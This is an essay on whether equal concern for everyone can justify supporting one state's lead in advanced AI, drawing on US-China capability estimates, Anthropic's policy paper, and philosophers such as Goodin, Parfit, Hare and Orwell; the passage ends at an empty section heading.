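# Impartial reasons for supporting the most benevolent state's lead in advanced AI

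## The argument and its premises

According to the impartial argument for supporting a state's lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), someone who cares equally about every person can have good reason to want a particular state ahead, because that state would use its lead best for everyone. Politicians more often argue from their own country's security and prosperity. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both can support the same policies, such as limits on computer chip exports.

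Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which can already write software, find flaws in it and carry out long tasks with limited supervision, and the stronger systems that developers expect to follow. A state has a lead when its AI systems, or its use of them, are ahead of every rival's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that develops the Claude models, divides the competition into four fronts: how capable a country's models are, how well its own firms and agencies adopt them, how much of the world runs on them, and whether the country stays politically stable while its economy changes. A state could be ahead on one front and behind on another. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states, but a much smaller lead can still matter a good deal.

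People in countries such as Peru or Kenya have reason to care which state leads in AI, partly because the first state to gain a new capability can use it on others before they can defend themselves. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in the whole of 2025. A model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack, and people in every country depend on much the same software. Anthropic also argues that authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and that capable AI could remove that need, both in the country that builds it and in the countries that buy it. Faster medical research could help billions of people around the world if the leading state let the results spread. A close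 race may also tempt developers everywhere to release systems before they have tested them properly, in which case the size of the gap matters to everyone, whichever state leads. Most of this is still forecast, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but the cyber capability can already be measured.

### Who competes, and how large the gap is

States compete in AI largely through the companies that build the systems. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier, the most capable level anyone has reached: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, has released a strong model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks having so many developers is itself an advantage for China, because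 the country could stay in the contest even if one or two of them failed badly.

The United States is ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. These figures use model data up to December 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gets similar results from its own tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

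*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published by Tom's Hardware in late November 2026, gives a more recent estimate. It starts from a September figure by Mozilla, which put open-weight models (which anyone can download and run, and many of which are Chinese) three to six months behind the frontier. According to the article, the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stop distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. At the time, the best public American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks, and the best Chinese model scored 47.

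The gap looks close to zero by other measures. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* says that Stanford University's AI Index judged the gap to have "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis from the autumn, based on a benchmark where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4.

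However, a percentage of a test score is a poor measure of how many months one model trails another, and a worse measure of how it handles harder tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 varied widely by test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%. A model can therefore nearly match the leader on one benchmark and still be half a year or more behind, and the estimates in months are probably the better guide. But those estimates are also open to question. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI sees the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it roughly constant at the time of the DeepSeek V4 Pro test, and it raises the suspicion that the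 agency has a political agenda. Rankings also go out of date quickly. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September.

In late 2026, the American lead in AI models is roughly three to nine months. That is enough to matter for cyber attack and defence, but far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

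### Equal concern

Equal concern, or impartiality, means giving an interest the same weight whoever has it, regardless of nationality. An interest in not going to prison for one's opinions counts as much in Xinjiang as in Ohio. Impartiality does not require that people end up with equal shares. It also leaves open how to combine interests, for example by adding them up or by giving priority to the worst off. About one person in 25 lives in the United States, and nearly four in five live in neither the United States nor China. Effects on third countries therefore make up a large part of what an impartial person has to weigh, though American and Chinese debates tend to overlook them.

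Patriotism means giving extra weight to one's own country and its people because they are one's own. A patriot may care a great deal about foreigners and still side with compatriots when their interests conflict. The national interest is a standard for judging policies by their effect on one state's security, wealth and influence. Officials may have a duty to apply that standard whatever their private sympathies.

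Neutrality means helping no party to a contest, or helping all of them equally. Equal concern is owed to people, and a contest between states can go better or worse for people, so equal concern need not require neutrality. It would take a further argument to show that this is enough to justify taking sides, meaning acting to help one party win.

### The five premises

Call the favoured state A. The argument runs as follows.

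1. Everyone's interests count equally.
2. Which state leads in advanced AI makes a large difference to people everywhere.
3. State A would use a lead better, for people everywhere, than its rivals would.
4. Supporting A makes its lead likelier, at a cost that the gain outweighs, and no available option is better.
5. No moral constraint forbids supporting A.

So anyone, of any nationality, has reason to support A.

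The conclusion applies to "anyone" because no premise mentions who is doing the reasoning. If the premises are true with the United States as A, a Chinese citizen has the same reason to support an American lead as an American has. A can stand for any state, so someone who believed that China would use a lead best could substitute China. If no state satisfies premise 3, the argument does not support any state's lead.

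Premises 2 to 4 have a simple piece of arithmetic at their core. Let V(A) stand for how well things go for everyone, with all interests weighted equally, if A leads, and V(R) for how well they go if its strongest rival leads. Let d be the amount by which support raises the probability that A leads, and let C be the cost of that support to people everywhere, including any added risk of war or of careless development. Support does better than doing nothing only if

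d × (V(A) − V(R)) > C.

Premise 2 implies that the difference in the brackets is large, and premise 3 implies that it is positive. Premise 4 is about d and C. Suppose a policy raises the probability of A's lead from 70% to 75%. Its expected benefit is a twentieth of the difference, so if C is larger than that, the policy is bad, however much better A may be than its rival. People who are confident of premise 3 can easily overlook this.

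The formula treats leading as all or nothing, but most real choices affect only the size of the lead. In the replies to Tomás B.'s *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a much-debated forum post by a citizen of neither country, one commenter observes that people rarely choose between artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) in America and in China. They are more likely to be choosing whether China gets there six to twelve months after the United States or three to six. The term in brackets then becomes the value of a few extra months. That value could still be large, but it is harder to estimate than the difference between a world dominated by one state and a world dominated by the other, and it may well be much smaller.

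Premise 3 is only comparative, so a person could accept it while thinking poorly of every candidate, including State A. Premise 4 includes the clause about other options because, if both candidates are bad, an agreement to slow down or some form of shared control might serve people better than a victory for the less bad one. Premise 5 is needed because an act can have the best results of any available and still be wrong, for instance because it subjects people to a power they have no say in.

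### How close Anthropic's paper comes

Anthropic's paper, published on 14 May 2026, argues that democracies must lead in AI and describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When American companies release a much stronger model in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the controls still let chips through, Chinese models stay a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting AI to work faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

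Some of the paper's reasons are impartial, in that a Peruvian could accept them without caring about American power. Automated repression would fall first on Chinese citizens, and the paper says explicitly that a transition led by authoritarian regimes is likely to go worse for their own people as well as for others. Surveillance systems that China exports help autocrats elsewhere. A close race would weaken safety precautions in both countries, and the paper adds that talks with China on AI safety are more likely to succeed when the American lead is large. The stated concern is "risks to humanity" from any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI.

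Other reasons in the paper concern American national interests. It cites Chinese access to critical American infrastructure, the balance between the Chinese and American militaries, and the loss of technology that American investors paid for. It also cites the prospect of American AI becoming the backbone of the world economy and of more leverage over Beijing in trade. These may be good reasons for an American official, but an impartial reader can use them only if what is good for American security or sales is also good for people at large. That is sometimes easy to show, since a cyber attack on hospitals is bad whichever country they are in. It is not easy to show for market share, and the paper does not really attempt it.

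Of the five premises, the paper asserts the second outright and argues for part of the fourth. It answers two worries about chip controls, that they will speed up China's own chip industry and that they will force Chinese developers to find cleverer methods. Its evidence for the third premise is mostly about the Chinese Communist Party's record, and it largely assumes that democracies would use a lead well. It implies equal concern in places but never states it. It hardly discusses moral constraints on seeking the lead, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has elsewhere proposed limits on what democratic governments should do with AI. It also compares only two scenarios, a commanding lead and a dangerous race, so the lead is bound to look like the better option.

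The target lead of 12 to 24 months is roughly two to three and a half times the average gap that Epoch AI measured. The paper argues that it is achievable because the American advantage is far wider in chips than in models, citing an analysis that projects Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concludes that the working assumption is "the larger the better". Amodei, in an essay that Qian quotes, says a lead would let democracies slow down for safety's sake without falling behind. That purpose is impartial, and it suggests a limit, since the lead only needs to be as long as the slowdown. A patriot can accept "the larger the better",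 but someone with equal concern for everyone has to ask at what point a larger lead stops helping people outside the leading state and starts to put them at its mercy.

Anthropic also stands to gain from what it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers and asks the government to keep chips from them, act against distillation and promote exports of American AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. It adds that in February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

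Because Anthropic has a commercial motive, its claims are worth checking against a source with less to gain, though the motive does not make them false. On safety, the evidence is mixed. The paper cites a CAISI finding that a 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 a year later, the model refused most malicious cyber requests even under a jailbreak. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused to help develop working attacks on software. Anthropic's complaint therefore has some merit, but the contrast with American models is less stark than the paper's figures suggest.

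### Where an impartial and a patriotic supporter part

Two Americans might both support tight controls on chip exports to China, one out of equal concern for everyone and the other out of patriotism. As long as they expect an American lead to be good for Americans and for everyone else, their conduct doesn't reveal which motive each has. Suppose the controls work, the lead grows to 18 months, and a later administration uses it to press poorer countries into trade terms they would otherwise refuse. Compared with a world in which neither country had taken the lead, 340 million Americans each gain one unit of welfare, and two billion people elsewhere each lose half a unit.

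The impartial supporter weighs a gain of 340 million units against a loss of a billion and now opposes the controls, even though they are making her own country richer. The patriot can go on supporting them for the same reason as before if he gives a compatriot's interests a little more than three times the weight of a foreigner's, because the weighted gain still outweighs the loss.

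## How equal concern can justify taking sides

Someone who backs one state out of equal concern for everyone has an impartial reason for a partial act. This is not a contradiction, even though people often use "impartial" to mean "not taking sides", because a person is only ever impartial towards a particular group and in a particular respect. On Bernard Gert's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses, a person is impartial towards a group in some respect if her conduct in that respect doesn't depend on which members gain or lose. The entry gives the example of a professor with children who also sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in how she looks after them and among the candidates in how she judges them, while caring far more about her own children than about anyone else's.

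### Parent, referee and relief worker

A parent who spends most of her income on her own child favors that child over others. An impartial person, who gives every child equal weight, can still approve, because children in general do better when each has adults who put that child first.

A referee has to be impartial in his conduct. He must apply the rules to both teams in the same way, even if a win for one would please far more spectators. One team may still get six penalties and the other none.

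A relief worker in a war gives out bandages according to need. If nine in ten of the wounded belong to one army, that army's soldiers get nine-tenths of the bandages, and she is still impartial. She is also neutral, because she avoids helping either army win. The Red Cross lists impartiality and neutrality as separate principles, and it stays neutral for a practical reason, since armies that didn't trust its staff would not let them reach the wounded. Equal concern for the wounded gives her a reason to stay neutral only because neutrality helps her reach them.

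In *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, Hooker separates three things that philosophers call impartiality: applying good moral rules without favour, using impartial benevolence as a direct guide to action, and assessing the rules themselves from an impartial standpoint. A referee applies rules without favour. A parent who favours her own child follows a rule that an impartial assessment would approve. Someone who decides which state to support by asking what would be best for everyone is using impartial benevolence as a direct guide. This is the most demanding of the three, because she has to act on her own judgement of what is good for humanity, without a rule or role to guide her.

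### Looking after one's own

Philosophers who believe in equal concern have long had to explain why people should take special care of their families and compatriots. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view ... of the Universe", and he thought a rational being must aim at the good of everyone. Thomas Nagel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, accepts that everyone is equally important but asks whether this should dominate our practical reasoning, given that each of us has a life of our own to live. The argument for supporting a state's lead doesn't depend on the answer to Nagel's question, because it is meant only for people who do care about everyone equally and want to know what follows.

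Even so, Sidgwick expected people to do most of their good close to home, where they know what is needed and can do something about it. R. M. Hare developed this idea into a two-level theory. At the critical level, an imaginary "archangel" with complete knowledge and no human weaknesses works out what would be best for everyone. At the intuitive level, real people, who are short of time and inclined to favour themselves, rely on fairly simple dispositions. We use critical thinking to choose these dispositions. Hare thought that if mothers tried to care equally for all the children in the world, children would be worse looked after, so the archangel would want mothers to love their own children best.

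In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) applies this kind of reasoning to nations. He first points out that states must sometimes treat foreigners better than their own citizens, which is awkward for anyone who thinks compatriots always come first. A state may conscript its own citizens and tax them when they live abroad, but it may not do the same to foreigners living abroad. It may allow a factory to release fumes that harm its own citizens, but not fumes that drift across the border. Goodin concludes that shared nationality cannot be what ultimately matters.

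Goodin argues that special duties are general duties that have been assigned to particular people. He imagines hundreds of people on a beach watching a swimmer drown. Everyone has a duty to see that the swimmer is saved, but if they all dive in, they will get in one another's way and more people may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients are likewise better off when each has a particular doctor than when each gets an equal share of every doctor's time. He thinks national boundaries work similarly, making each state's officials responsible for a particular part of humanity.

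Because duties to compatriots get all their force from general duties, they are weaker than they first appear, and general duties can sometimes override them. A system in which every state argues for its own people works only if everyone has a competent protector. Refugees and stateless people have none, so Goodin holds that all states are jointly responsible for them, just as a whole hospital is responsible for a patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error. He adds that it would be wrong for any state to press its citizens' claims strongly to the disadvantage of people who have no advocate.

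Hare and Goodin both justify looking after one's own, which is different from backing the best state. Goodin's scheme makes American officials responsible for Americans and Chinese officials responsible for Chinese people, whichever government is better. A Kenyan official is responsible for Kenyans, and has no reason under the scheme to want either the United States or China ahead unless Kenyans would benefit. If a division of labour were the only impartial case for partiality, impartial reasons would support each state pursuing its own citizens' interests.

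On Goodin's account, the lifeguard example does not connect the two arguments, because a lifeguard's special responsibility comes entirely from having been appointed, not from the qualities that made her a good choice. Being by far the most capable state would therefore not be enough to give it a special responsibility for everyone. If only one person can reach a drowning swimmer, she has a duty to try even if nobody appointed her, but the rescue does not put her in charge of the beach. Similarly, a state that alone could stop a disastrous cyber attack might have a duty to stop it, but this would not give it authority over other countries afterwards.

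David Miller's *The Ethical Significance of Nationality*, which appeared in the same issue of *Ethics* as Goodin's article, takes the contrary view that national ties carry moral weight of their own, which does not have to derive from duties to humanity. Seglow (2010) describes associative duties in general as grounded in the relationship between the people who owe them and the people to whom they owe them. This idea is easiest to accept for families. William Godwin, an early utilitarian, imagined a fire in which you could rescue either a great public benefactor or your own mother, and he chose the benefactor. Most people recoil from this. Hare could reply that the world goes better if people are disposed to save their mothers, but many would find that an odd reason for saving her, since the fact that she is your mother seems reason enough.

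Philosophers disagree about whether nationality resembles family in this respect. Goodin doubts it, because the best arguments for partiality concern the personal attachments around which people build their lives, and people never meet most of their compatriots. He also objects that Miller gives reasons to respect national feeling where it exists, but no reason why anyone ought to have it. But some people have died for their country, and many do build their lives partly around it.

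If Miller is right, an American has an extra reason to support the United States and a Chinese citizen has an extra reason to support China. Each still has the impartial reason too, which may favour the same country or the other one. A Kenyan's national ties favour neither power as such. Miller's view therefore complicates the impartial argument much more for American and Chinese citizens than for people elsewhere.

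### Voting for the good of others

Voting is a closer parallel. A voter who chooses the candidate she thinks best for the whole country takes sides, but people don't usually accuse her of giving some citizens less weight than others. However, one vote almost never decides a national election, so voting for other people's sake can seem pointless.

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, a two-page letter to a philosophy journal, explains why it may not be. He imagines an American presidential election in which a single vote has a chance of one in 100 million of making the difference. The better candidate's victory would benefit 200 million Americans. Multiplying the two gives two, so the expected benefit of a vote is twice the average benefit per person, and voting is worthwhile if that average is more than half the cost of voting. Parfit compares the voter to a nuclear engineer. It may be irrational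 to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but few of us would say the same about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million. He returned to the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan developed it in *Voting as a rational choice* (2007). The core is a short formula:

expected value of a vote = chance of deciding the election × number of people affected × average benefit to each.

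Gelman (2007), in *If anybody knows those Freakonomics people*, gives figures for the United States. Suppose one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election that affects 300 million people, and the better candidate would improve each person's life by the equivalent of $50. The total at stake is $15 billion (the post mistakenly has $1.5 billion), so the vote has an expected value of $1,500. To a selfish voter, the same vote is worth $50 divided by 10 million, or practically nothing. The large number in the formula comes entirely from benefits to other people, which is why Gelman says it is irrational to be selfish when voting.

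Most of the dispute is about the chance that one vote decides the election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) uses polls from the week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate this chance at about 1 in 10 million in the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. On the average figure, the vote in the example would be worth $250. Other models give chances as small as 10⁻⁹⁰, which no plausible benefit could make up for. These models typically treat each voter as a coin with a known bias, which makes a tie among millions of voters all but impossible if the bias is even slightly away from a half, but nobody knows the bias that precisely.

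Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's way round the problem. The argument assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. With n voters, the underdog wins in about n/2 of the possible results. If the peak is on the favourite's side, none of those results is more likely than a tie, so a tie must have a probability of at least 2p/n, where p is the underdog's chance of winning. With 100 million voters and an underdog who has a 20% chance, that gives at least 1 in 250 million. The bound applies to elections decided by a single national count, and it becomes very small when the result is almost certain. But in a contested election, the chance of deciding the result falls roughly in proportion to the population, while the number of people who benefit rises, and the two effects nearly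 cancel. Barnett's *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* reaches a similar conclusion, against the prevailing view defended by Jason Brennan and others. Barnett argues that voting to change the outcome is rational if electing the better candidate would benefit the average person by at least twice the cost of voting and the chance of deciding the result is not too small.

The same calculation applies to an engineer, an official or a voter who could slightly raise the chance that a better state leads in AI. It has the same form as d × (V(A) − V(R)), with the difference between the two leaders written as the number of people affected times the benefit to each. An impartial person would count everyone, but Gelman's $15 billion includes only Americans. If the same candidate's policies cost each of the nearly eight billion people outside the United States $2, the total loss abroad would be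 close to $16 billion, and an impartial voter should prefer the opponent.

The value of a vote also depends on how likely the voter is to be right about which candidate is better. Suppose she is only 60% sure, and her candidate would do as much harm if she is wrong as he would do good if she is right. Her vote is then worth 60% of $1,500 minus 40% of $1,500, which is $300. If she is only 50% sure, it is worth nothing. One reader of Gelman's 2007 post objected that an altruistic voter must think she knows better than other people what is good for them, and that not everyone can be right about that. This matters less in an election, because the other people vote too and can outvote her.

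Most of the people affected by a contest between states have no vote in the United States, and people in China cannot vote out their national government either. A Kenyan who thinks someone supporting one state's lead is wrong about what is good for Kenya cannot express that disagreement by voting in either country.

A contest in AI also has no agreed procedure. The losers of a fair election have a reason to accept the result, because they took part on the same terms as the winners. A contest in AI depends on investment, talent, access to chips and perhaps sabotage, and a losing state has accepted no rule that makes the result binding. It may also respond to the other side's efforts by spending more or taking greater risks. Unlike a vote, a subsidy in one country can easily lead to a subsidy in the other, in which case d may be smaller than the supporter thinks and C larger.

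Finally, the result may be permanent. Voters who choose a bad president can usually remove him after four years, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might keep it for good. Permanence raises the value of choosing the right state, which is why some people think the contest matters so much, but it also raises the harm of choosing the wrong one by just as much. So the voting argument shows that a small chance of helping very many people can be a good reason to take sides, but not that one may do so by any means available, because voting is innocent largely due to the procedure around it.

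### The foreigner test

None of the premises depends on who is reasoning, so the argument should give a Kenyan or Chinese citizen the same reason to support an American lead as it gives an American. We can test any reason for an American lead by asking whether it would still make sense as a reason for them. Reducing the risk that anyone shuts down hospitals with a cyber attack passes this test, but keeping American armed forces ahead passes only with a further claim about what those forces would do for other people.

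David Hume drew a similar distinction in the eighteenth century. Hume says that a man who calls someone his enemy or his rival speaks the language of self-love. When he calls someone vicious, he expects everyone who hears him to agree, so he must take a point of view he shares with them. In the Stanford entry's example, I may agree that Rasputin is your enemy without thinking him mine, but if I agree that he is depraved, I must think so too. Someone who calls China a rival is speaking as an American, but a Chinese citizen could accept or dispute the claim that a government would use AI to imprison people for their opinions on the same evidence as anyone else.

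A Chinese citizen may well dispute the argument. She might say that few governments have raised living standards as fast as hers has since the late 1970s, and that she has seen the results. The argument can pass the test without persuading every foreigner, as long as those who reject it do so because of what they expect the two states to do, not because the favored state is foreign to them. A Chinese citizen who accepts the argument may also have duties or fears that weigh against acting on it, and whether it would commit her to disloyalty is a separate problem.

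Passing the test isn't enough to show equal concern, either. The Stanford entry points out that an elitist could sincerely expect everyone to agree that the powerful have more rights than ordinary people. Someone might likewise offer the whole world a reason that gives some people's interests almost no weight. The reasoning must also give the Kenyan's interests as much weight as an American's.

A supporter can also apply the test to herself by asking whether she would support the other state if the evidence about the two were reversed. An American who cannot imagine any evidence that would lead her to support China probably has a patriotic reason as well as an impartial one. Her conclusion could still be true, but she would have good reason to check it with people who are less attached to the result.

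George Orwell's choice between America and Russia is a useful example because he was a citizen of neither and liked neither system. Newsinger's *‘The Lesser Evil’* (2016) describes an article that Orwell wrote in 1947 for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, which did not publish it. Orwell thought Britain was too weak to stand alone and, if western Europe failed to form a union, would eventually have to follow one great power or the other. In that case, he wrote, "everyone knows in his heart that we should choose America". He was a socialist who considered the United States politically backward and the most capitalist country in the world. In Newsinger's reading, he still preferred it because people could go on working for a better society under American domination but not under Soviet domination.

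That is a comparative judgement, and it doesn't require admiration. It also concerns which victory would leave more room for correcting mistakes, which may be easier to judge than which country is better overall. But Orwell's support was a last resort. He wanted a socialist United States of Europe. In a review that year, he suggested other ways out: the Soviet regime might become more liberal in a generation, or the great powers might be too frightened of atomic weapons to use them. Both hopes were partly borne out, although the first took longer than he suggested.

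Orwell was writing about British policy, so his reason wasn't entirely impartial. An Indonesian or a Guatemalan might have weighed the two powers differently. Newsinger also thinks Orwell exaggerated Soviet ambitions, and that this led him to give a secret government propaganda department the names of people he suspected of Soviet sympathies. Choosing a lesser evil seems to have made it easier for him to help with things he might otherwise have opposed.

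A socialist from continental Europe who had settled in England gave American readers the same reason that summer, in the *London Letter* in the New York magazine *Partisan Review*. The letter calls the choice between America and Russia "easy and obvious" and assumes that American readers will agree, though many people in Britain still hoped to avoid it. It appeals to the difference between democracy and totalitarianism, which was as good a reason for someone in Budapest as for someone in New York.

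### The case for staying neutral

Many people will still think that an impartial person should stay out of the contest. Judges recuse themselves when they have a stake in a case, and someone who joins one side may soon start to excuse whatever that side does, as Orwell's list of names suggests. Both powers have also done serious wrongs, and people may see no reason for an impartial person to help one of them win the future if she wouldn't trust either with it.

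One reply is that treating two states alike can be a bad way of treating people equally. The Stanford entry describes a father who tosses a coin to decide which of his two sons will get a family heirloom, although he has already promised it to one of them. The toss is impartial, but it ignores the promise, which ought to settle the matter. Similarly, if one state would treat people much better than the other, helping both equally or helping neither ignores a fact that ought to settle which one to support.

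Neutrality also affects who wins. Suppose the Dutch government allowed ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, to sell to every country on the same terms. This would treat the United States and China alike, but it would mainly help China catch up, because China is much further behind in chips than in models. Even a government that declines to take sides must have some export policy, and any policy will help one side more than the other.

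Orwell (1942) put this point more harshly. In a reply to critics in *Partisan Review*, he wrote that anyone who hinders his own side's war effort automatically helps the enemy, and he called pacifism "objectively pro-Fascist". He took the charge back in his *Tribune* column of 8 December 1944, which Student Activism (2010) reprints. He now thought that judging people only by the effects of their actions was dishonest and made their behavior harder to predict, since a pacifist and an enemy agent behave very differently when they have a chance to commit treason.

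Staying neutral forgoes a chance to help the better state, but it isn't the same as working for the rival. Suppose someone could raise the probability that the better state leads from 70% to 75%. If she stays neutral, it remains at 70%, five percentage points lower than she could have made it. If she worked for the rival, it might fall to 65%.

The reply to the complaint that both sides are flawed has a similar weakness. The letter in Partisan Review (1947) mocks readers who answer every criticism of the Soviet Union by asking about Chiang Kai-shek or the treatment of black Americans. It argues that if people had taken that attitude in 1933, there would have been no antifascist movement, and Britain under a reactionary government would have had no right to fight the Nazis. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only a blameless state deserves support, but much of its force comes from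 how bad the Nazis were. Where the difference between two states is smaller or harder to judge, the flaws of the better one may be large enough to change the conclusion.

Equal concern can therefore lead a person to neutrality, but only after she has thought about the two states and what she can do. If she has no idea which state would be better, taking sides has an expected benefit of about zero and real downsides. Some people also do more good by staying neutral even when they have a clear preference. A scientist who runs safety talks between American and Chinese laboratories is in much the same position as the relief worker. If either government came to think she was working for the other, the talks would probably end, and people in both countries would be less safe.

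## What benevolence means when said of a state

According to premise 3, State A would use a lead better, for people everywhere, than its rivals would. We need to settle what it means to call A "more benevolent" on this basis before comparing any two states. Benevolence is ordinarily a quality of people, who can wish others well. A state has no feelings and may change its government every few years, and many scholars of international politics think that states only ever look after themselves.

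### Whether a state can have good will

Some philosophers doubt that a group can want anything. Anthony Quinton thought that when we call the industrial working class determined to resist a law, we only mean that all or most industrial workers are. On this view, a benevolent state would be one whose members are all or mostly benevolent.

List and Pettit, in *Group agency*, argue instead that group agents really exist, over and above the people who make them up. List (2019) explains in *Group Responsibility* that an agent needs a representation of how the world is, goals, and the capacity to pursue those goals in light of that representation. Even a thermostat just about qualifies, since it measures a room's temperature and acts to bring it to a target, and a state qualifies much more easily. List adds that social scientists cannot explain what states do without ascribing beliefs and goals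 to them, as Cold War theorists did when they modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He argues that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have reason to believe that it really has that property.

A sceptic could reply that we can often explain a state's decisions without mentioning what the state wants. One might explain an American decision on chip exports, for example, as the result of a quarrel between officials, members of Congress and chip companies. But a group can also reach a decision that none of its members agrees with. List gives the example of a court with three judges. A defendant is liable only if he did a certain act, the contract prohibited it and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three think he is not liable. Yet each condition has two votes out of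 three, so if the court votes on the conditions instead of the verdict, it will find him liable. A government could similarly do something that every minister thinks wrong. Counting the kind people in a state is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do, and one has to look at how it makes decisions.

On List's account, a moral agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right and be guided by that judgement. He thinks an organised group can have procedures for this, and that whether it does depends entirely on its design. But *The Moral Agency of Group Agents* raises doubts about List and Pettit's model on the grounds that emotions such as guilt and indignation are essential to moral responsibility. Tuomela and Mäkelä (2016), in *Group Agents and Their Responsibility*, accept that corporations can function as agents but deny that they have inner mental states and feelings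 like those of their members.

A state's laws, officials and habits could reliably lead it to do things that are good for foreigners, and premise 3 requires no more than that. The state need not feel compassion, just as a health service can look after its patients reliably without feeling sorry for them. If benevolence did require compassion, these criticisms might well show that no state is benevolent.

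### The realist objection

Realists, one of the main schools in the study of international relations, accept that states are agents. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, they hold that states pursue their own security and national interests and struggle for power. Some realists also deny that any ethical standards apply between states.

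In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), the leading realist John Mearsheimer argues that states compete for power because there is no world government to protect a threatened state, other states have the means to attack, and their future intentions are "simply unknowable". A state that wants to survive therefore does best to be especially powerful, so states seek advantages at one another's expense even if none of them initially wished to do harm. This reasoning applies equally to kind and cruel states. If it fully explained how states behave, A and its rival would behave alike, and premise 3 would be false whichever state we put in A's place.

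Other scholars think Mearsheimer goes too far. According to The National Interest's *The Best Defense*, defensive realists think that states struggle for power only until they feel reasonably secure, which would leave a secure state free to pursue other aims. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, calls the theory a major advance but says it gives "short shrift" to much of international politics besides the competition for power and security. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, objects to the theory's hidden assumption that states put survival above everything else. That assumption seems false, since governments regularly fund pensions and foreign aid with money that could have bought weapons.

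Realism is also least informative about a state with a decisive strategic advantage, which is the case that matters most here. Mearsheimer's explanation depends on fear of other states, and such a state would have much less to fear. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, accepts that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed, although he did not think the end of the Cold War had changed them enough. An unmatched lead in AI would change them far more. The leading state might then become generous or take whatever it wanted.

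Safety does not make a state benevolent, as Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta shows. In 416 BC, Athens gave the island of Melos a choice between surrender and destruction, and told the Melians not to appeal to justice, because the strong take what they can and the weak have to accept it. Melos was no real threat, but the Athenians destroyed it anyway and went on to attack Sicily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Thucydides as showing that power without moderation leads to a desire for more power. So we still have to ask what a particular state would do once it was safe.

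### Motives, conduct and effects

Suppose a state's scientists use AI to develop a cheap malaria vaccine, and its government offers the vaccine free to every country. The government's motive may be kindness or a wish for a better reputation abroad. Giving the vaccine away is good conduct in either case, but how much good it does depends on whether the vaccine works and whether clinics can keep it cold.

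Premise 3 is about a state's expected effects, not its motives. A child who doesn't get malaria is just as well off whatever the responsible minister's motives were. The premise uses expected effects because a supporter must choose before anyone knows the actual ones.

Motives and conduct are still important as evidence. A state's past conduct is easier to observe, but all of it took place when other states could retaliate. A government that has kept its treaties for fear of retaliation might break them once that threat is gone. Knowing its motives would help us predict this. If the government gave away the vaccine to win friends, it may see no reason to give away the next one when it no longer needs them, whereas a government that wanted to prevent malaria would still have its reason.

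### Whose good counts

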